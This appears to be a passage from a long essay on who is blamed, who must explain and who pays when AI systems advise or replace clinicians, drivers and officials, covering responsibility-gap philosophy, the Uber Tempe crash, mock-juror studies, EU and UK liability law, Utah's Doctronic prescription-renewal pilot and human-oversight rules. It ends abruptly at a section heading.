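Sparrow imagines an autonomous aircraft that deliberately bombs soldiers who are trying to surrender. He thinks the programmers are not to blame if they disclosed the risk, or if the system has learned to make choices they could neither predict nor control. The commanding officer is not to blame either, if the aircraft really chose its own target. Sparrow also rules out blaming the aircraft, because we can only blame something we could punish, and a machine can't be punished if it can't suffer. He compares such weapons to child soldiers, who make choices that their commanders don't fully control but are too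 young to be fully responsible for them. He concludes that using these weapons would be unethical, because respect for the enemy requires that someone can be held responsible for each death.

The comparison with child soldiers may undermine his argument. Most people would blame a commander more for sending children into battle than for sending adults, because he knew children should not make such decisions.

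Sparrow also doesn't extend his argument to every unpredictable machine. If a weapon's autonomy means only that it sometimes hits the wrong target, he accepts that the officer who ordered its use is responsible, as with long-range artillery. A program that reads brain scans is much more like artillery than like his imagined aircraft, because it has no aims of its own and does not choose to miss a bleed. By Sparrow's standard, then, case (c) may involve no responsibility gap.

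### What a hospital controls

Himmelreich (2019) disputes the second premise in *Responsibility for Killer Robots*, arguing that a commander who sends out an autonomous weapon controls whether to take the risk of using it, even though she doesn't control which target it bombs. On his definition, a person controls an outcome if it would happen in all relevantly similar situations in which she gives the order, and in none in which she doesn't. Similarly, a hospital director who lets a program report scans alone controls whether patients face the risk of a misreading with no radiologist there to catch it, even though she doesn't control whether the program misreads this man's scan.

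Suppose the program reports 10,000 scans a year, and tests show that it fatally misses a bleed in 2 of every 10,000. The director can't know who will die, but there is about an 86 percent chance that at least one patient will die this way within a year.

Matthias had already argued that error rates don't settle who is responsible for an error, since knowing that 97 percent of lifts work almost perfectly is no guarantee against one. Himmelreich answers with the example of a killer who has two captives and a machine that kills one of them at random. The killer doesn't control which captive dies, but he is plainly responsible.

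Unlike the director, the killer means to do harm, so Himmelreich adds the case of a mountain rescue commander who orders a risky attempt to save an injured climber. The climber and one of the rescuers die. The commander has to answer for taking the risk, but she is blameworthy only if she was negligent or reckless, or failed in some similar way.

The same approach seems right for the director. If radiologists would fatally miss 3 bleeds in every 10,000 scans, and she had good evidence that the program would miss only 2, she owes the man's family an explanation but doesn't deserve blame. If tests showed that the program would miss 6 and she installed it to save money, she is to blame, although she never saw his scan. She could know either figure without understanding how the program reads a scan.

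Even the better program may miss some patients whom a radiologist would have saved, and this man could be one of them. A lower average miss rate will be little comfort to his family, and the director should be able to tell them why she thought the trade-off acceptable.

Himmelreich limits his claim to people who had a real choice. If a health ministry had ordered the hospital to use the program, the ministry would have to answer for the risk. He also defends only the claim about control, and foresight is a separate question. A director whose vendor had concealed bad test results could not have foreseen the danger, so much of the blame would fall on the vendor.

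The philosopher Sebastian Köhler bases responsibility on using certain agents as instruments. On this view, it matters less that the program "decides" than that the hospital uses it for the hospital's own purposes, as it uses the scanner.

### Whether somebody has to be to blame

The fourth premise is open to doubt because, under Himmelreich's definition, a gap exists only if a person who had done what the machine did would have been responsible. A careful radiologist can miss a small bleed without being at fault, so there is no gap in blame when a program makes the same mistake. A gap can arise only from mistakes that would have been a person's fault, such as overlooking a large and obvious bleed.

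Matthias accepts that some losses are nobody's fault. He describes a technician on Earth who steers a vehicle on Mars through a sandstorm, with radio signals taking 20 minutes to arrive. If the vehicle falls into a hole, nobody is responsible and society bears the cost. He therefore needs a reason to treat a learning machine's mistakes differently. One possible reason is that companies choose to build such machines and profit from them. That is a good reason to demand an explanation and payment, but a weaker reason to insist that someone is to blame.

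Danaher (2022), in *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps*, argues that some responsibility gaps are welcome. His argument concerns tragic choices, in which every option leaves a serious moral claim unmet. For example, a physician may be able to save only one of two patients, aged 80 and 50. She can persuade herself that there was no real conflict, hand the choice to someone else, or make it and live with the consequences. Each response has drawbacks. Danaher thinks that handing some such choices to a machine can reduce these drawbacks, because no other person has to carry the burden, but only if people accept that nobody will be responsible in the usual way.

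Danaher's argument about tragic choices fits the program's threshold better than the misread scan, which was not a tragic choice because a correct report would have wronged nobody. A lower threshold catches more bleeds but sends more healthy people for further tests. Somebody still has to set it, so the program only moves that choice from the radiologist to whoever configures the software.

Danaher acknowledges the concern that people will use autonomous machines to shirk their duties. He also reports a distinction between having nobody to blame, nobody to give a public account and nobody to pay damages. A hospital could accept that nobody was to blame for a particular death and still make sure that somebody explained it publicly and somebody paid damages.

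Others deny that there is any gap. According to Danaher, Daniel Tigard holds that if neither the machine nor any person is a fitting target for blame, the demand for blame is mistaken. Oimann and Tollon, in *Responsibility Gaps and Technology*, trace much of the disagreement to an older dispute over how much resentment and similar reactions matter to responsibility. Someone who thinks anger is justified only when it has a fitting target will side with Tigard, but someone who thinks anger can be justified without one, and still needs one, will find something missing in case (c).

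*What responsibility gaps are and what they should be* (2025) argues that the concept of a responsibility gap is defective and should be split into a problem about knowledge and a problem about control. The hospital cases give some support to this kind of split. If nobody knows whose error led to the death, the hospital needs an investigation. If everyone knows, but the person responsible on paper could not have prevented it, the hospital needs to change her job.

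### Too many people to ask

Kiener thinks that AI creates too much responsibility, not too little. On his account, a person is answerable for a harm, even if she was not at fault, when she caused or contributed to it and had a duty to guard against that kind of harm. In case (c), the people answerable could include the engineers who trained the program, the testers who passed it, the designers of its display and the director who installed it. Each person's responsibility does not shrink when others are also responsible.

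But the family can't question forty people, and it would be unfair to pick one at random. Kiener proposes that somebody suitable *take responsibility* by declaring that she will answer for the harm. The director could do so before the program issues its first report. She would be answerable for her part in any mistake even without the declaration, but making it would make it fair for the family to turn to her.

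A declaration can't make someone blameworthy. Marc Champagne and Ryan Tonkens proposed that senior commanders accept, in advance, blame and punishment for whatever their autonomous weapons do. But blame implies fault, and a commander who took every reasonable precaution doesn't become careless because she promised to accept the blame.

Critics can reply to Kiener that explanations are no substitute for blame. He answers that once people reliably explain and justify their part in a harm, it is unclear why anyone would also need to blame them, unless the inquiry finds that they were at fault. This is persuasive for honest accidents, but it depends heavily on how good the answers are. If a director can say only that the program met its specification, the family may still learn nothing. Someone would have to find out whether the program missed the bleed because the bleed was small or because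 last month's update had introduced a fault.

### The moral crumple zone

Blame can also fall wrongly on a person who had little control over the automated system that failed. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish coined the term *moral crumple zone* for this. Just as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside, this person absorbs the blame, which protects the system and the company behind it.

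One of Elish's cases is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. A valve stuck open and let cooling water escape. The indicator in the control room showed only that the system had signalled the valve to close, but the operators took it to mean that the valve had closed. They cut back the emergency cooling, and part of the reactor core melted. Explanations of the accident stressed operator error, although the control panel was misleading and the operators' training had not prepared them for this fault.

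The radiologist in case (b) could be in the same position. If the hospital sends her 60 scans an hour that the AI has already marked as normal, she has a minute for each. She has formal authority over the report but very little real authority, and her name is still on it when the man dies. Sparrow raised this problem when he asked whether a fighter pilot is responsible for destroying the wrong target if he had to rely on an AI to tell friend from foe. Utah's protection for Doctronic's named prescribers addresses one version of this problem.

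A crash in Tempe, Arizona, is a harder case. In March 2018 a self-driving test car operated by Uber struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked her bicycle across a road at night. The safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, was supposed to watch the road and take over if necessary. The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates transport accidents in the United States, found that she had been looking at her phone and named her failure to monitor the road as the probable cause.

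The board also found serious faults at Uber, including in its risk assessment and its supervision of drivers. The software detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact but never identified her as a pedestrian, because Uber had not designed it to expect people crossing away from a crosswalk. Uber had disabled the Volvo's own emergency braking whenever Uber's software was driving, and had reduced the crew from two people to one.

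In 2019 a county prosecutor found no basis for criminal charges against Uber. A grand jury indicted Vasquez for negligent homicide in 2020. She pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023, and the judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation.

Vasquez deserves some blame. According to the board, an attentive driver would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe, so she had some control and failed to use it. But Uber had assigned one person to watch for rare events for hours, a task that Bainbridge warned even motivated people can't sustain. Her inattention was foreseeable, and Uber was in the best position to foresee it. If responsibility is not a fixed amount to be divided, her fault does not reduce the company's, yet only she faced criminal charges.

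### How mock jurors judge radiologists

Experiments on blame suggest that people would judge the radiologists in cases (a) and (b) differently. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) describes a study in which more than 1,300 members of the public acted as jurors. They read about a radiologist who had missed either bleeding in a stroke patient's brain or an abnormality in a patient's chest. The researchers randomly assigned each juror to one of five versions, one of which didn't mention AI.

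AuntMinnie's *If AI finds an abnormality that a radiologist misses, who's at fault?* reports that participants were more likely to hold the radiologist legally responsible for missing an abnormality if the AI had found it. Penn State's *How AI integrated clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* reports that they were less likely to do so when she had agreed with the AI than when she had disagreed. A missed abnormality therefore looks worse to jurors when the AI had found it than when the AI had missed it too, although the patient suffers the same harm.

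This is partly fair, because the AI's flag in case (a) warned the radiologist about the bleed and gave her a better chance of preventing the death. But the jurors knew that the flag was right, and she didn't. Dismissing a flag may be reasonable if 19 of every 20 are false alarms, but she needs a good reason if only 1 in 20 is. Participants judged radiologists less severely when the researchers told them the AI's error rates.

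A radiologist who knows how jurors think has a reason to report every flagged bleed, even when she believes it is a false alarm. Doing so would protect her from case (a), but healthy patients would undergo unnecessary tests. She does not have the same reason to accept the AI's finding that a scan is normal, because jurors would hardly blame her for finding a bleed that the AI had missed. The experiments concern missed abnormalities, so they show pressure only to accept the AI's warnings.

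The same research group then tested whether the radiologist's way of working matters. The preprint *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice claims* reports on 282 participants who read about another hypothetical case. Of those told that the radiologist had reviewed the scan once, nearly 75 percent thought she had failed in her duty of care, compared with 53 percent of those told that she had reviewed it twice and reached the same wrong conclusion. If the two groups were equal in size, the 95 percent confidence interval for the difference is about 11 to 33 percentage points.

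A second look is evidence of care, so it can reasonably reduce blame. But a hospital could require one purely for legal protection, and a hurried second look would not help the patient. AJMC (2026) cautions that the study can't predict what happens in real cases, and that a second review may not help when the AI also misses the abnormality, as in case (b).

Both experiments put a radiologist on trial, so neither tests case (c). Without a radiologist, jurors would have to judge the hospital or the vendor. They might blame either more severely, or treat the death as a technical failure that was nobody's fault.

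### With and without a radiologist

The table gives the most plausible answers for the three cases, leaving aside who has to pay.

| Case | Who may be blameworthy | Who must explain what |
|---|---|---|
| (a) Radiologist overrode a correct AI | The radiologist, if she dismissed the flag carelessly; the hospital, if it left her with an AI that raised constant false alarms | The radiologist: why she rejected the warning |
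| (b) Radiologist followed a wrong AI | The radiologist, if she had time to look properly and didn't; the hospital, if it gave her too little time | The radiologist: why she agreed. The hospital: how it expected her to check |
| (c) No radiologist | The director, if the evidence for the program was poor; the vendor, if it hid problems | The director: why nobody looked. The vendor: what went wrong |

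In case (b), the radiologist's signature gives the family someone to ask, but it can also obscure who made the decision. The hospital can point out that a radiologist approved the report, the vendor that its program only gave advice, and the radiologist that she relied on a tool the hospital had given her. In case (c), nobody can use the radiologist as an excuse. Accountability for the policy is clearer because the hospital decided to let the program report alone, and a court or an inquiry can examine who made that decision and on what evidence.

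There is less accountability for the individual death, because no person looked at this man's scan. Nobody can explain their reading of it to his family or apologise for missing the bleed. The family loses little if the radiologist in case (b) would only have glanced at the scan, but a good deal if she would have examined it carefully.

Good records can make up for some of this. *Responsibility in Machine Age Warfare* (2026), from DKI APCSS, a US Defense Department institute, argues that human decisions in war have always been opaque, and that an AI's record of the information it considered and the options it rejected can help hold a commander accountable. In the hospital, a log might show that the program put the chance of a bleed at 8 percent and reported any scan below 10 percent as normal. With a threshold of 5 percent, the scan would have gone to a radiologist. The family could then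 ask who chose the 10 percent threshold and why.

The log would not explain why the program gave a visible bleed only an 8 percent chance. A hospital can also keep the same log when the AI only advises, so the log is not a reason to replace the radiologist. Removing the radiologist takes away the one person the family could have asked, so it makes accountability clearer only if the hospital names someone else to answer for the program and gives that person the records and the power to change how it is used.

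## Who pays: liability, insurance and the duty to keep a human involved

The family of the man with the missed bleed may get a full explanation and still be without his income. Liability exists partly to compensate people like them. It also gives whoever expects to pay a reason to prevent future injuries, and economists have mostly studied this second purpose.

### The cheapest way to prevent a harm

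The legal scholar Guido Calabresi argued in *The Costs of Accidents* (1970) that the law should put the cost of an accident on whoever could have avoided it most cheaply. Under a related test that the American judge Learned Hand proposed in 1947, a party is negligent if it skips a precaution that costs less than the harm it could be expected to prevent.

Suppose a hospital handles 10,000 prescription renewals a year with a program that makes 20 dangerous errors. Each error that reaches a patient does $50,000 of harm on average. A clinician, the hospital and the developer can each take one precaution, and the figures are again invented:

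| Who | Precaution | Yearly cost | Share of remaining errors removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinician | Spends an extra minute on each order | $30,000 | 50% |
| Hospital | Connects the program to its laboratory records | $45,000 | 25% |
| Developer | Tests every update on thousands of difficult cases | $120,000 | 60% |

If all three take care, 3 errors a year reach patients. Each precaution is worth its cost even when the other two are in place. Without the developer's tests, for example, 7.5 errors would get through, which adds $225,000 of harm to save $120,000. What the three actually do depends on who expects to pay:

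| Who pays for the harm | Who takes care | Errors reaching patients | Care plus harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| **AI advises** | | | |
| Clinician | Clinician | 10 | $530,000 |
| Developer | Developer | 8 | $520,000 |
| Each pays a third | Clinician | 10 | $530,000 |
| Anyone who skipped a worthwhile precaution | All three | 3 | $345,000 |
| **AI decides** | | | |
| Clinician named on the order | Nobody | 20 | $1,000,000 |
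| Hospital or developer, if it skipped a worthwhile precaution | Both | 6 | $465,000 |

When the clinician always pays, the developer doesn't run the tests, because it would be spending $120,000 to save somebody else $300,000. Splitting the bill equally doesn't change this, because the tests would save the developer only a third of the $300,000, or $100,000, which is still less than they cost.

A fault rule works better because a party that skips its precaution can't make careful parties share the damages. But a court must be able to tell what each party should have done, and developers' tests are hard to inspect from outside. The rule also leaves three injured patients without compensation, because everyone was careful and so nobody was at fault.

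When the AI decides, the clinician no longer sees the order before it goes out, so making her pay for errors doesn't prevent any. The hospital and the developer can still act to prevent them, and if both do, the total cost is $465,000. That is $120,000 more than the best result with a clinician checking, so replacing the clinician pays for itself only if it saves more than $12 per renewal in clinicians' remaining time and in delays to patients. A hospital that doesn't pay for the errors has no reason to make that comparison.

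The economist Ronald Coase would have objected that a liable clinician could pay the developer to run the tests, and both would gain. A large hospital group can make a similar bargain by demanding that the developer cover its losses, but neither the patient nor an individual physician who uses whatever her employer has bought can do so.

### Malpractice law when the AI advises

Courts judge a physician by what a reasonable physician would have done. *Ethical and Legal Challenges of Partially and Fully Autonomous AI in Healthcare* reports that most legal experts still hold the human professional responsible for a decision that an AI only suggested. It also warns that the standard may rise, so that a physician could be negligent for not using an AI tool once it is accurate and widely used.

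*Augmentation or erosion?* explains that, for now, a clinician who follows a wrong AI recommendation may be liable for the misdiagnosis, while one who rejects a right recommendation may be liable for ignoring available information. *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability* (Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues, 2026) starts from American experiments in which lay jurors were more likely to hold physicians liable if the physicians had rejected the AI's advice. In some other countries, court-appointed experts largely decide whether a physician is liable, and they may give less weight to the mere fact that the AI disagreed.

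Actual cases are scarce. *Augmentation or erosion?* cites a September 2026 opinion article reporting that NHS Resolution, which handles negligence claims for England's health service, had received its first claims naming AI as a possible factor.

Lawton, Porter and Habli (2025), in *Avoiding the AI ‘Off-Switch’*, call clinicians in this position *liability sinks*, because they absorb liability as a heat sink absorbs heat. The liability sink is the legal counterpart of the moral crumple zone. Their team ran mock consultations in diabetes and obstetrics, with real clinicians, actors as patients and several designs of AI support. Clinicians and patient representatives broadly agreed that the clinician would be liable if the patient came to harm. The team thinks this is correct under current law, because British product liability rules date from 1987 and fit AI badly.

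They recommend that until Parliament revises those rules, AI tools should give clinicians information, such as the risk of a ruptured uterus, but no recommendation. This would spare clinicians from justifying a decision to overrule a machine. It could also harm patients when the recommendation would have been better than the clinician's own choice. And clinicians can feel nearly as much pressure from a risk score of 40 percent as from the words "recommend a caesarean". In NHS hospitals, a public scheme usually pays the damages, so clinicians mainly risk their registration and reputation. The developer's financial incentive is just as weak, since the health service covers the damages.

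Under the American *learned intermediary doctrine*, a drug company meets its duty to warn patients by warning the physician who prescribes the drug. Etkin and Joralemon (2026), in *Who bears liability when AI gives bad prescribing advice*, argue that the doctrine works differently when an AI advises the clinician than when it advises the patient directly. Their example is a chatbot that wrongly reported no interaction between Paxlovid, a Covid drug, and verapamil, a heart drug. If no physician stands between the software and the patient, there is no longer a reason to let the maker meet its duty by warning a physician. Etkin and Joralemon also think ordinary malpractice law may require clinicians to ask patients whether they have taken prescribing advice from an AI.

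Since January 2026, a company that developed, modified or used an AI can't defend against a claim in California by arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. The claimant still has to prove the rest of the case.

### Europe's new product liability rules

The European Union has moved some of the cost towards developers. Its revised Product Liability Directive, due to apply to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, makes the manufacturer of a defective product pay for injuries even if nobody proves it was at fault. The directive counts software, including AI, as a product.

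Several of its rules address the problems in the worked example. A manufacturer can't reduce what it owes the patient because a third party, such as a clinician, also made a mistake, although national law may let it recover part of the money from the clinician afterwards. It can't limit its liability to the patient by contract, and it stays liable for defects introduced by its own later updates. Courts can order it to disclose evidence. They can also presume a defect or a causal link if the claimant shows that it is likely and technical complexity would make proving it excessively difficult.

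The patient still has to show a *defect*, meaning that the product wasn't as safe as people are entitled to expect. That is easy if an update deleted a drug-interaction rule. It is much harder if the program is wrong in 20 of 10,000 cases and physicians are wrong in 30, because a product that makes fewer mistakes than physicians may not be defective. Courts have yet to decide whether to judge such a program by its overall error rate or by the individual mistake.

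The directive binds companies only through national laws, which all 27 member states have to pass by the same date. In a country that is late, a patient generally can't rely on the directive against a private company and would have to sue under the older law. Software on the market before the date also stays under the old rules, unless a later update changes it substantially. National law still governs claims against a hospital for careless use of AI, since the European Commission withdrew a separate proposal on AI liability in 2025.

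*Will AI Replace Physicians in the Near Future?* notes that EU law doesn't adjust liability to the level of autonomy a manufacturer declares. In 2017, the European Parliament recommended that greater autonomy should mean greater responsibility for whoever trained the system. That would be the right direction in the worked example, because when the system is autonomous, the clinician can no longer take precautions but the developer still can.

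### Taking liability off the driver

Britain has gone furthest in moving liability away from the person, though for cars rather than medicine. Under the Automated Vehicles Act 2024, a vehicle counts as driving autonomously only if nobody has to monitor it or the road, ready to intervene immediately. A company that wants to sell such a vehicle must become its *authorised self-driving entity* and answer to regulators for how the vehicle drives. The law requires the vehicle to drive at least as well as careful and competent human drivers.

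The person in the driving seat, called the *user-in-charge*, is immune from prosecution for how the vehicle drives itself. She loses that immunity if the car prompts her to take over and she fails to do so in the time allowed. She remains responsible for matters such as insurance. Under an earlier law, from 2018, the insurer pays the injured person when a self-driving vehicle causes an accident, without the victim having to find a fault in the software first. The insurer then tries to recover the money from whoever was responsible, such as the manufacturer.

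The government aims to have the full scheme working in the second half of 2027, so nobody knows yet how well it deters bad engineering. But the principle would suit the renewal program. A physician would be responsible for the cases the program escalated to her, from the moment she had time to deal with them, and the company would be responsible for the rest. The Act also bars a company from claiming that a vehicle drives itself while still relying on someone to watch it. That arrangement failed in Tempe, where Uber's car drove itself and the law treated the woman watching it as the driver.

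### What Doctronic's insurance covers

In Utah's renewal pilot, a company and the state settled these questions by contract. The company, Doctronic, says that it has a malpractice policy covering its AI and that this ensures the AI is held to the same legal standards as a doctor (Nolan, 2026, *As Utah gives AI the power to prescribe some drugs*). Its co-founder Adam Oskowitz said "we will take the risk" (Salivio, 2026, *Utah tests AI to renew prescriptions without doctors*).

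Liability insurance pays only when someone it covers owes damages. A program can't owe damages, so a person or organization has to be liable before the insurer will pay.

At the start of the pilot, however, Doctronic's terms of service disclaimed liability. Stanford Law School's *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026) summarises a March commentary by Michelle Mello, who questioned who was accountable for errors under those terms. In May the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy found a clause stating that the company "cannot be held liable for medical malpractice". Another capped damages at $200 or six months of fees, whichever was greater. At $4 a renewal, the cap would have exceeded $200 only for a patient with more than 50 renewals in six months. In the worked example, the developer's tests cost $120,000 and prevent 12 injuries if nobody else takes care.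 With damages capped at $200 per injury, the tests would have saved the developer $2,400.

The office proposed deleting the malpractice clause and lifting the cap for renewals. Doctronic's *Terms of Service* now do both. They recognise a relationship between the patient and a physician at an affiliated medical practice, and treat each renewal as "the practice of medicine by that physician", "whether or not that physician reviews an individual renewal".

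The patient therefore has someone to sue. But under the new terms, the physician of record, like the clinician named on the order in the worked example, is held responsible for errors she has no chance to catch. In the state agreement, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy protected named prescribers only from some professional discipline and preserved patients' legal remedies, so a patient can still sue her. The affiliated practice's insurance would presumably pay. That is better than the example suggests, because the businesses running the program would bear any higher premiums. But a malpractice payment on her behalf would still normally go on her record in a national database.

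The company's own liability for renewals is now capped at the limits of the relevant insurance, which the clause does not specify. If one faulty rule caused 100 patients $50,000 of harm each and the limit were $3 million in total, each patient would get $30,000. The terms also require individual arbitration and bar class actions, so patients would have to bring their claims separately unless they opted out of both provisions within 30 days. They could still use small claims courts.

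Evidence may be another obstacle, because the agreement exempts the program from the usual telehealth duty to keep medical records and make them available to patients, although Doctronic's proposal promised to log every decision point. Nonalgorithmic's *Who renews your prescription?* (2026) summarises an article in *JAMA Internal Medicine* in which Jaiswal and colleagues count five parties who could be responsible: the developer, a contracted physician who reviewed earlier requests, the state agency, the pharmacy and the patient who accepted the terms. The state has made sure it won't have to pay, since Doctronic agreed to cover any claims against the office and the licensing division.

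In June, Mello told Marketplace's *Utah is experimenting with a new role for AI* (2026) that it was unclear whether the company would carry the responsibility a signing doctor normally has, and that courts had not resolved this, mostly because no one had brought the question to them. The revised terms answer part of her question by assigning responsibility to the physician of record. They do not settle whether a court would compare the program with a reasonable physician, as Doctronic's account of its policy implies, or treat it as a product, in which case a claimant would have to show a defect. A claimant would get some support from the company's own description, quoted in *The First AI Drug Prescriber* (Aaron and Robertson, 2026), of an assessment that "mirrors the clinical decision-making process a licensed physician would follow".

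### Whether federal law allows it

Sara Gerke, Glenn Cohen of Harvard Law School and Ravi Parikh of Emory University doubt that a state can authorise such a system at all. In Technology Networks' *Autonomous AI Prescription Renewals Raise Clinical and Legal Concerns*, Gerke explains two objections from their paper in the *New England Journal of Medicine*. If the program is a medical device, the FDA would normally have to review it before it came to market, even for a pilot, and doesn't appear to have done so. Federal law also requires a prescriber to authorise a refill and defines a prescriber as a "practitioner licensed by law", which Gerke says means a human on the plain reading.

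A bill before Congress, the Healthy Technology Act of 2025, would let AI prescribe under certain conditions. The bill suggests that its sponsors thought current law needed changing, though legislators sometimes propose bills only to remove doubt. Lowell Schiller, a former FDA chief counsel, told Salivio that the system could fall under state authority because it functions as a practitioner, and that the FDA might hold back as it has with medical marijuana.

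Doctronic's revised terms may help it answer the second objection, because they make a licensed physician the prescriber and have the program authorise renewals under her protocol. Utah's officials and its licensing board disagreed about whether approving a protocol amounts to authorising a particular refill, and the same question arises here.

Federal regulators' silence doesn't protect the company from lawsuits by patients. If a court decided that the pilot broke a federal safety law, a patient could use the breach as evidence of negligence, and an insurer might argue that its policy doesn't cover unlawful prescribing. Utah can waive its own rules, but JD Supra's *Utah Approves AI for Prescription Refill Process* says that such waiver agreements are not quite a safe harbour from all liability.

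### What the EU requires of human oversight

Legislators who don't trust the courts to settle liability can require a person to stay involved. The best-known such rule is Article 14 of the EU's AI Act, which covers *high-risk* systems, including many used in medicine, credit, hiring and public benefits. Developers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The overseer must be able to understand the system's limits, watch for faults, stay aware of automation bias, interpret the output, override or disregard it, and stop the system. Another article requires the organisation using the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

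Article 14 generally permits decision replacement because it does not require a person to approve each case, whereas GDPR Article 22 restricts decisions based solely on automation. A program that renews prescriptions by itself could comply with Article 14 if a trained person watched it and could halt it. An exception covers some uses of remote biometric identification, such as face recognition, where two people must verify a match before anyone acts on it.

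For the uses the Act lists, such as credit scoring and benefits, these duties were due to start on 2 August 2026, but amendments adopted that year postponed them to 2 December 2027. For AI in regulated products, such as medical devices, the amendments postponed the start from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028. Until then, a European patient can't rely on Article 14. After that, Article 14 may help her even if no regulator acts, because the new product liability rules let a court presume a product is defective when it breaches a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent the kind of harm she suffered.

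### Green's objection

Ben Green's *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) examines 41 policies that call for human oversight of algorithms in government. Some restrict decisions made only by a machine, some stress that officials keep their discretion, and some require "meaningful" human involvement. Green argues that these policies fail in two ways.

The first problem is that all three kinds of policy assume people can tell when an algorithm is wrong, and the research Green reviews suggests that they mostly can't. People defer to bad advice, override good advice and may introduce biases of their own. The second is that the promise of human oversight lets an agency justify adopting an algorithm that would otherwise be unacceptable, even though the oversight doesn't work. When something goes wrong, the agency and the vendor can blame the official who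 was supposed to oversee the algorithm.

The experiments with fact-checkers and radiologists broadly support the first claim, though the fact-checkers did better than the AI when it was unsure. The second claim is about politics and is hard to test by experiment. Utah gives it some support, because the state defended the renewal pilot by pointing to a physician's approval that the later phases remove. The worked example adds an economic reason for concern. If the law requires a clinician in the loop and also makes her pay for every error, it forces the developer's customers to supply someone who takes on the developer's liability.

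Green would reverse the burden of proof. An agency would first have to show that using the algorithm is appropriate and that evidence supports the proposed form of oversight. The public would then review the justification before the agency could go ahead. This is demanding, and agencies could treat it as mere paperwork too. But a hospital could meet the evidence requirement with the planted-error test described earlier.

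Defenders of oversight rules can reply that a person who can stop the machine is useful even if she judges individual cases no better than it does. Suppose a program renews 400 prescriptions a day, and a bad update makes it harm 1 patient in 50. A supervisor who notices the complaints and halts it after two days limits the harm to 16 patients, compared with 240 if nobody can stop it until the monthly review. Noticing a sudden rise in complaints takes much less skill than finding one wrong order among hundreds.

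This is a good argument for giving a supervisor current figures and a stop button, but a weak one for requiring a signature on every order, the kind of rule Green's evidence counts against most. The button also works only if she is free to use it. If her employer loses $50,000 for each day the program is off and she has to justify every stoppage, she will wait for more evidence while patients take the wrong tablets.

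### Licences, strict liability, insurance and audits

One alternative is to *license the AI* as a practitioner. The physician Eric Bressman told Perrone that Utah has in effect already given a medical licence to something that isn't human, and he and other experts want AI prescribers to meet standards as rigorous as those for doctors. A licensing board could test a program on thousands of cases, limit what it may prescribe and stop every copy at once by revoking the licence. But approval of one version would be weak evidence that the next is fit to practise. Software also can't be deterred by the threat of losing its licence, as a physician can, so the penalty would have to fall on the company.

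A licence also compensates nobody, so its terms matter. The Cicero Institute's *AI Clinical Services Act* (2026), a model bill from an advocacy group, would require companies in a sandbox to carry insurance and would limit their liability for non-economic damages, such as those for pain. It presents the limit as a way to attract companies while keeping them accountable for negligence. Such limits do the most harm to patients who have no wages to lose, such as retired people, who are also likely to take many of the drugs on Utah's list. Public Citizen, a consumer group, instead wants prescribing to remain attributable to an accountable physician. Doctronic's new terms do attribute each renewal to a physician, but attribution achieves little when the physician has no control over the renewal.

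*Strict liability for deployers* would make the hospital or company running the AI pay for the harm it causes, whether or not anyone was careless. Victims would not have to prove a defect, and a hospital would have to weigh the AI's errors against the clinicians' time it saves. But if the rule applied only to machines, it could keep a safer program out of use. Suppose a hospital reads 10,000 scans a year and its radiologists, though careful, fatally miss 3 bleeds. The hospital may owe nothing. If a program would miss only 2 and each death costs $1 million, the hospital would owe $2 million a year after switching, but one more patient would die each year if it didn't switch. Applying the same rule to human mistakes would remove this distortion, but it would mean rewriting malpractice law.

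*Compulsory insurance* protects patients when a company can't pay for the harm it causes. A start-up with $5 million that injures 500 patients at $50,000 each owes $25 million, and without insurance the patients would recover at most a fifth of that. Insurers can also reward safety by charging careful companies less, as they do with drivers, but they have far less data on medical AI. Doctronic reported 2,317 refill requests to Utah from January to September, of which its AI completed fewer than 600, according to Nonalgorithmic. In 13 of the reviewed renewals, both physicians disagreed with the AI over a safety concern. These are too few cases to price the risk of a rare, severe injury. One faulty update can also injure patients in many places at once, whereas most of a car insurer's drivers won't crash on the same day.

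When the AI decides, strict liability for the deployer, backed by compulsory insurance, comes closest to what the worked example requires. It makes someone who can prevent the harm pay for it, and the insurance ensures that there is money to pay. Clinicians would remain liable for their own carelessness in the cases they handle.

Insurers and courts would need better evidence, which an independent audit could supply. Utah has ten volunteer clinicians reviewing Doctronic's results, according to Nonalgorithmic. The state said it was exploring a standardised process with third-party auditors, Reason reports in *Utah's AI Prescription Experiment Faces Resistance From the Medical Establishment* (2026). An auditor whom the company chooses and pays has a reason to be lenient, while one who works for the insurer has more reason to look for faults, because the insurer will pay for harm caused by any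 faults the auditor misses.

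## When authority over other people may be delegated to a machine

Compensating people for harm doesn't settle whether a machine should have had power over them. Someone who lets a program manage her savings delegates her own choice, and she can take it back. A benefits agency that lets a program stop people's payments delegates power over others, who never agreed to the arrangement and usually can't leave it.

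Doctronic's patients chose the service and could have asked a physician instead. Self-driving cars are a mixed case, because the passenger has agreed to the risk but pedestrians such as Elaine Herzberg have not. Without consent, the machine's power needs another justification, and the most obvious candidate is that it decides better.

### When people do better by obeying

The legal philosopher Joseph Raz developed this kind of justification in *The Morality of Freedom* (1986). His *normal justification thesis* holds that one party normally has authority over another if the second would act better on the reasons she already has by following the first's directives than by deciding for herself. For example, a hiker who knows nothing about avalanches should stay off a slope that a ranger has closed, because she already has reason to avoid being buried and the ranger can judge the snow better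 than she can. Raz adds that the ranger's order should replace her own assessment of the slope. If she weighed the order against her own guess each time, she would reintroduce the mistakes it was meant to prevent, much as the fact-checkers did when they overrode GPT-4o's confident estimates.

An accurate program could apparently meet this test as well as a ranger could. But Raz also held that a binding directive must at least be presented as someone's view of what people should do. A program that outputs a probability has no such view, so an agency would have to adopt the output as its own and take responsibility for it.

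Raz also recognised that on some matters it is more important for people to decide for themselves than to decide well. Even if a program could pick better husbands for women than they pick for themselves, that would not give it authority over whom they marry.

### The bail study

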